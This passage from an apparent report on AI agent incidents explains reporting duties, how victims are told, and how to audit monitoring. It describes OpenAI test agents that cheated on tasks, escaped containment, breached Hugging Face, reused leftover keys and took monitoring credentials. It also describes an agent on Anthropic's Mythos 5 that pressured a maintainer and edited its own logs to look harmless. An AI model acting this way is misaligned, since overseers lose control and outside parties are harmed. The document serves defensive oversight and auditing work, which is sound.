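Both companies found evidence connecting the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's responders had saved files that the agents left in an outside storage account, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace those credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and in its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Attribution would probably have taken longer if OpenAI had deleted the files instead of saving them, or had waited to contact Hugging Face until it was sure who was responsible.

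The records later showed far more than either company knew in July. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the roughly 700 that attacked were a small minority. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already found the expected answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it. They kept attacking for days, although this could not improve their scores.

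Recorded reasoning helped to rule out simple confusion. It showed, as an access log alone couldn't have, that one agent had noted that it was attacking an outside company, "potentially outside intended scope", and that this was arguably unauthorised.

Investigators need broad access to reach such findings. OpenAI gave the outside team more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but an earlier report by METR (2026) had noted gaps in the data, and OpenAI did not supply a fuller set until mid-August. The agents had also obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, so investigators in a case like this need logs that the agents could not have altered.

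### Recovery and what OpenAI changed

After the failure on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared system, closed the weakness it had found and told the software's maker. It resumed testing on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached the internet. OpenAI had closed one route but kept the impossible tasks and the same persistent model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. Before restarting an agent, an organisation should therefore ask how its task and training rewarded looking for a way out, as well as how it found one.

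On 19 July, agents in a separate test found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work with the model family, but on 29 July the company found another version still running. A complete register of running agents would make it easier to find both leftover keys and models that are still running.

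OpenAI's other changes fall into four groups:

- stricter isolation, with separate layers of network control so that one failure doesn't open a way out
- monitoring of reasoning and actions, with the goal of covering every workload where a model has tools
- training and testing against unsafe behaviour in internal models as well as released ones
- written rules on which behaviour to escalate, who decides to pause or restart, and how to tell affected parties

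OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors on the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch the next one. The changes to decision-making may matter more, since OpenAI had the relevant information weeks earlier.

### What carries over to deployed agents

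All of this happened in testing, without the safeguards that customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding agent could cut the tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on one kind of task, but the results make it unlikely that the July figures describe ordinary use.

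The organisational failures could easily recur at a deployer. At the benefits agency, the helpdesk might see odd requests, the security team might see a burst of denied logins, and a manager might see a wrong approval. Someone has to be able to connect these signs and stop the agent. Deployers also have a harder choice than OpenAI had, because stopping a benefits agent delays payments, whereas pausing a test delays research. The deployer therefore needs a manual process ready before it can reasonably stop the agent on weak evidence.

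A deployer can't retrain the model or search other customers' traffic for the same fault, so it needs the developer's help. The contract should specify whom to call, how quickly the developer will preserve its logs, and who will tell outsiders about the incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as still needing clarification.

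### Who must report what, and when

In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang and Kodama (2025) describe rules in several countries as converging on published safety frameworks for advanced models. Reporting deadlines still differ. The deadlines below come from each law or code as first adopted, so companies should check for later amendments.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
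|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Binding; start date unclear for the same reason as Article 72's |
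| EU code for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Code voluntary; Article 55's duty to report "without undue delay" binding since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in urgent cases | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
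| New York RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it occurred; 24 hours after a payment | CISA | Passed in 2022; duties start only with CISA's final rule |

The 2026 changes mostly affect timing. The EU's amendment postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, along with deployers' duty to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. Poireault (2026), in *US*, reported in late September that CIRCIA was expected to move forward soon but that key details were still uncertain.

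Outside these laws, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process. The declaration is not a statute, and without a definition of which incidents count, developers can't be sure what to report.

Probably none of the duties in the table clearly covered the worst known incident of this kind. The test agents weren't a high-risk system. The Next Web points out that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model, and the AI Act excludes models used only for research before they go on the market. The code might cover GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the incident, in which case OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it. California's law would probably have applied only if the agents' secret messages counted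 as the kind of deception it covers, which lawyers could dispute. CIRCIA puts the duty to report on the organisation whose systems suffer the incident, not on the company whose agent caused it.

### Telling the people an agent has harmed

Every recipient in the table is a public body. None of these rules makes reporting to the victim the main duty, although the victim is the one who can change passwords, warn customers or shut down a damaged system. Data protection laws often require a company to tell people when someone has stolen their data, but that duty usually falls on the company that held it. Hugging Face had to work out whom to warn about an attack by somebody else's agent.

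Affected organisations can wait months to be told about an incident. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, Hoefer reports, and the police criticised the delay. Services Australia learned only after twelve weeks that an OpenAI agent had opened its files.

A short legal deadline would have helped the Philadelphia police only a little, because most deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, and Anthropic was unaware of this one for most of the delay. A law that sets only a notice period puts no pressure on companies to look for incidents. Regulators could require reports to state when the event happened, when the company detected it and when it told those affected, which would at least reveal slow detection.

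A company should notify the affected party as soon as it has credible evidence linking its own agent to an incident, even if some details may later prove wrong. The first message should include the times, network addresses and credentials involved, and someone to call. Companies investigating a human attacker sometimes delay notice to avoid alerting the attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to a company's own agent, which the company can stop.

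### Near-misses and liability

Hoefer argues that near-misses should be reported because they occur more often than accidents and reveal weak controls before anyone gets hurt, and notes that GovAI, a research organisation, recommends extending reporting rules to them. The events of 5 July support this argument. Agents had taken over an internal system but harmed nobody outside, which was arguably already a control incident under the October definitions. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the breach of Hugging Face, but the report would have helped only if an official had read it and acted at once.

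The main objection to reporting near-misses is that there would be too many reports. Many AI researchers think hundreds or thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), and near-misses must be even more common. An agency that received every blocked request would be overwhelmed by alerts, as a misuse monitor is. As a compromise, developers could send regular counts of near-misses by type, and full reports only where a single remaining safeguard prevented harm.

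Candid reports also create legal risk. A good one records what failed, what engineers knew and when. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would find this as useful as a safety researcher would. OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike, the security company it brought in, as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers. American companies often use this arrangement because it can keep experts' work out of court, though it doesn't protect the underlying facts.

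Other fields have reduced the legal risk of reporting without excusing the harm. CIRCIA bars courts from using a company's report as evidence, but plaintiffs can still prove the same facts from logs. In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but not after an accident or a crime. A similar rule for AI could protect prompt reports of near-misses and leave companies fully liable for injuries. Protecting everything in a report would go too far, because victims may have no other way to learn what an agent did to them.

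### Criticisms of the October practices

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do advise developers to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But both measures depend on the developer's cooperation, and a victim can't use the right channel until it knows whose agent attacked it, which Hugging Face didn't know for a week.

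Another criticism is that the document is voluntary and aimed at the companies least likely to need it. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed escapes in which models hacked real organisations or websites. The incidents were embarrassing enough to make those companies act without a law. Smaller developers and deployers have less public reputation at stake, and the practices mention deployers only as a possible audience. The agencies could reply that the technology is changing too fast for fixed rules, and that guidance issued about three months after the breach is more useful than a regulation issued in three years. That is a fair defence of keeping the technical advice voluntary, but a poor reason not to require companies to tell victims, because that duty doesn't depend on how agents work.

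Critics also object that leading developers rely on a few small non-profits, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test their models and investigate incidents. The practices encourage partnerships with independent auditors, but a developer can still choose the auditor and, as OpenAI did, the dates the auditor examines. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of that investigation more alarming than its findings. Replacing METR and Redwood Research would not solve the problem, because they have skills that ordinary security companies may lack, particularly in reading models' reasoning. It would help more to let investigators follow the evidence back to the first warning.

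## Testing whether the monitoring works

To learn whether monitoring works, an auditor has to stage something it should catch, then see who notices and what they do. Before the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI had a security tool that raised alerts, and it had staff on call to answer them. An auditor who only checked that these existed would have found nothing missing.

CISA already tests ordinary cybersecurity this way. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes how its red team, specialists who play the attacker, simulates a break-in at an organisation that has asked for one. In August 2026 CISA published the results of two such tests, which it ran at the same time with nearly identical methods. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one security team isolated machines within minutes, while the other didn't know about the attack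 until CISA told it afterwards.

eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the slower team had received alerts. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* explains that this team also had thousands of routine alerts to get through. The faster team worked for a water utility. CISA still gained full control of both networks, so quick detection wasn't enough by itself. A checklist that asked only whether each organisation received security alerts would have passed them both.

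### Six measures

Monitoring has no trusted standard, so auditors have to choose their own measures. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) suggests starting from claims that a developer should be able to defend, including that its monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect a rogue agent, and are themselves trustworthy.

The table expresses claims like these as numbers for the benefits agency's helpdesk agent. A planted case is a staged event that the monitor should catch, such as a test employee asking for read access and receiving the right to edit bank details.

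| Measure | How the agency can get it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activity covered | Divide the agent's changes that reached the monitor by all its changes in the staff directory | If the monitor supplies both numbers, the answer is always 100% |
| Recall on planted cases | Count how many planted cases raise an alert | Planted cases may be easier than real ones |
| False alerts per reviewer | Count the alerts each reviewer dismisses in a day, and recheck a sample of them | A monitor that is switched off has none |
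| Time from event to alert | Compare the directory's timestamp with the alert's | An average hides the slowest cases |
| Time from alert to action | Time how long staff take to stop the agent or clear the alert | Closing an alert unread looks fast |
| Share of tasks rebuilt from the log | Audit a sample of completed tasks | A sample drawn from the log leaves out tasks that never reached it |

A monitor can only catch harmful actions in the traffic it covers. When two outside researchers examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, they estimated that only about 75% to 94% of agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). At that coverage, a monitor that catches 95% of the harmful actions it sees would catch between 71% and 89% of all harmful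 actions. This assumes harmful actions are spread evenly across all traffic, but an agent that found the unmonitored part could do all its damage there.

The time to flag an agent and the time to stop it after the flag should be measured separately because they have different causes. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later. The agent ran for another two and a half hours after that, and a better monitor would have saved at most the first 15 minutes.

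### What a perfect score can prove

If a monitor catches all 30 planted cases, its true miss rate could still be about 10%. A monitor that misses one case in ten has a 4% chance (0.9^30) of catching 30 in a row, so the perfect score could just about be luck. By convention, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the miss rate that would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time. For a miss rate *m* and *n* tests, that means

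(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05

The solution is close to *m* = 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication use it for samples of more than 30 patients.

| Planted cases, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate | Three divided by the number of tests |
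|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The rule applies only when the monitor misses no cases. If it misses one, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and if it misses two, about 6.3. One miss in 300 cases therefore gives an upper limit of 1.6%.

The tests also have to be independent. If an auditor writes ten scenarios and makes 30 versions of each by changing names and dates, the monitor may catch all versions of a scenario or none. The auditor would then learn little more from the 300 tests than from ten.

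At one planted case per working day, the agency would need about 14 months to reach 300. If the vendor updates the model every two months, the agency could plant only about 42 cases per version, and even if the monitoring caught them all, its miss rate could still be as high as 7%. The agency can test the automatic monitor faster by recording cases and replaying thousands of them overnight, but replays don't test staff. If the agency stages one live drill a month and staff respond properly to all 12 in a year, their failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

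### Why real cases may be harder

The arithmetic gives the miss rate only for cases like the planted ones, which developers usually have to invent. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. This difference is far larger than the statistical uncertainty in a test of 300 cases, so an auditor should check the source of the cases before their number.

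Planted cases are often easy to catch because their writer knows the monitor's rules and unintentionally breaks one in an obvious way. They also tend to be short, while a real violation may be one step among 200 ordinary ones. The agency could ask someone who has never seen the rules to write the cases. It could also hide them inside long tasks and base some on its own past mistakes. Ortiz's ticket would make a good test case because every step in it looked reasonable.

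People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. An auditor who plants 50 cases in one afternoon will therefore measure reviewers at their most alert. Cases planted in live monitoring should be rare and unannounced, even though this makes the results less precise.

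NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations test their controls before relying on them by having both people and AI systems attack them, but that they use AI attackers only where a stray action couldn't harm a critical system. The water company should run tests with AI attackers on a copy of the chlorine controller, kept separate from the real one.

### An audit of 50 tasks

A log can look complete until somebody tries to use it. The agency could audit the helpdesk agent's log as follows:

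1. Draw 50 completed tasks at random from the ticket system. A task that never reached the agent's log can still turn up in this sample.
2. Give the log to someone who didn't work on those tickets and has no access to the other systems. For each task, this person writes down who asked for what, what the agent read and changed, and who approved it.
3. Get the matching records of the staff directory, approval system and mail server directly from the people who run them.
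4. Compare in both directions. Look for real changes that are missing from the reconstruction, and for actions in the reconstruction that no other system recorded.
5. Mark each task as rebuilt, incomplete or contradicted, and note which field caused the problem.

Here are three possible results, assuming that the log holds only the agents' own entries:

| Rebuilt from the log | Independent record | Mark |
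|---|---|---|
| Ortiz gained read access to reports | The directory also gave her the right to edit bank details | Contradicted |
| A former employee lost access; approver unknown | The approval system names the manager who agreed | Incomplete |
| A clerk joined one group at 14:05 | The directory shows the same change at the same time | Rebuilt |

If the auditor can rebuild 45 of the 50 tasks, the best estimate is that 90% of all tasks can be rebuilt, but the true share could be from about 78% to 97%. That is precise enough to show that the log needs work. If the auditor can rebuild all 50, up to 6% of all tasks could still fail.

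Only 20 of the agent's 500 daily requests are high-risk, so a random sample of 50 would include about two of them. The agency should draw another 30 from the high-risk requests and report them separately. It also shouldn't expect the audit to catch individual errors, because with about 10,000 requests a month, a sample of 50 has a 1 in 200 chance of including any particular request.

Independent records matter most when an agent may try to hide its actions. Scientific American describes an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 that escaped the limits of a test at UK AISI. It invented online identities and pressed a volunteer software maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute discovered the problem because its general monitoring had separately recorded unusual network traffic.

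### Who tests monitoring now

Developers test their own monitors and publish some of the results. They have all the access they need, but they choose the cases, the timing and what to leave out.

Government institutes mostly test safeguards by agreement with developers, who can decline. In 2025 OpenAI let UK AISI examine its safeguards against biological misuse, including unreleased prototypes and the reasoning of the models that check conversations. According to OpenAI, the institute sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the institute wants to help develop good practice, not impose requirements.

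The coverage estimate comes from the most thorough published test by outsiders. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research. They could read OpenAI's code, internal documents and the instructions given to its monitors, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, which covers the system as it stood on 21 July and leaves out the changes then in progress.

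The two researchers found several new weaknesses, including settings that could have switched off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR hasn't checked, according to Claims Journal. The test is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had serious gaps in July, but it doesn't show how well the monitoring worked in December.

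METR had much less access when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. A reviewer who sees only the report can find weak arguments in it but can't discover that a monitor is switched off.

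Newer arrangements place evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It notes that examining a finished model can't show whether the company's monitors cover all its agents, or how staff respond to an alert. Under an agreement announced in November, six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Their questions, listed in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), include whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls.

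OpenAI limited what the six may see. Other researchers think those limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors but notes that they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo, however, obtained the right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine. That right is valuable because readers can easily assume that auditors who found no problem looked everywhere.

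### Whether detection has fallen behind containment

After agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, developers quickly tightened the barriers around them. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do, and that nobody can contain or control what they can't see. Verma wrote the article for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The institute's earlier report on warning signs, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually. If so, good detection would leave time to intervene.

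Some containment works without detection. For example, the water plant's small chlorine pump limits the size of an overdose. OpenAI improved both its monitoring and its isolation after July, so developers haven't neglected detection altogether.

But Verma's argument holds for barriers that can fail silently, as OpenAI's rebuilt system did in July. The coverage estimate from METR and Redwood Research also supports it. It is harder to establish whether detection lags behind barriers, since nobody has measured the two on a common scale. Developers could help by publishing their monitors' coverage and response times alongside descriptions of their barriers.

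### How good monitoring goes bad

A monitor can get worse even if nobody changes it. If the vendor gives the helpdesk agent a new model that writes down less of its reasoning, a monitor that depends on that reasoning will miss more. This fits the trend that Taylor and colleagues found in successive models.

New tools mainly reduce the monitoring's coverage. An agent that gains a calendar tool may use it to send invitations to outsiders, and the mail monitor might not capture them. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' releases and make sure they could monitor each new feature before turning it on.

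Reviewers tire, particularly when nearly every alert is false. Their fatigue is hard to see in ordinary statistics because tired reviewers close alerts faster, which can look like efficiency. Planted test cases reveal it as soon as a reviewer dismisses one that the monitor flagged.

A target for fewer alerts can also lead a team to weaken the monitor deliberately. Suppose the agency's security manager has to halve the number of alerts by the end of the year. The team could repair a faulty rule that keeps flagging the same harmless change, or it could raise the threshold until half the alerts disappear, including those for harmful cases. Both meet the target, but the agency can tell them apart by replaying the same 100 planted cases before and after the change. If the monitor caught 95 before and catches 94 now, the team has probably removed false alarms, but if it now catches only 70, the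 team has made the monitor worse. An agency that sets a target for fewer alerts should therefore also set one for recall, and have someone outside the team measure it.

The following events should trigger a new test. The intervals and percentages are reasonable starting points that no standard prescribes.

| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model in the agent or the monitor | All recorded cases, plus new ones produced with the new model |
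| A new tool, permission or sub-agent | Coverage, then planted cases that use the addition |
| A changed threshold, rule or instruction in the monitor | Recall and false alerts together |
| Alerts halve or double within a month for no known reason | Coverage, then a sample of dismissed alerts |
| A backlog of alerts, or many new reviewers | Live drills |
| An incident or near-miss that raised no alert | That case and variations on it, and the log of similar tasks |
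| Six months without any of these | Everything, including the log audit |

The agency may not hear about the first trigger, because a vendor can replace a model without announcing it. The agent's log should already record the exact model version for every task, so a simple rule can raise an alert whenever the version changes.
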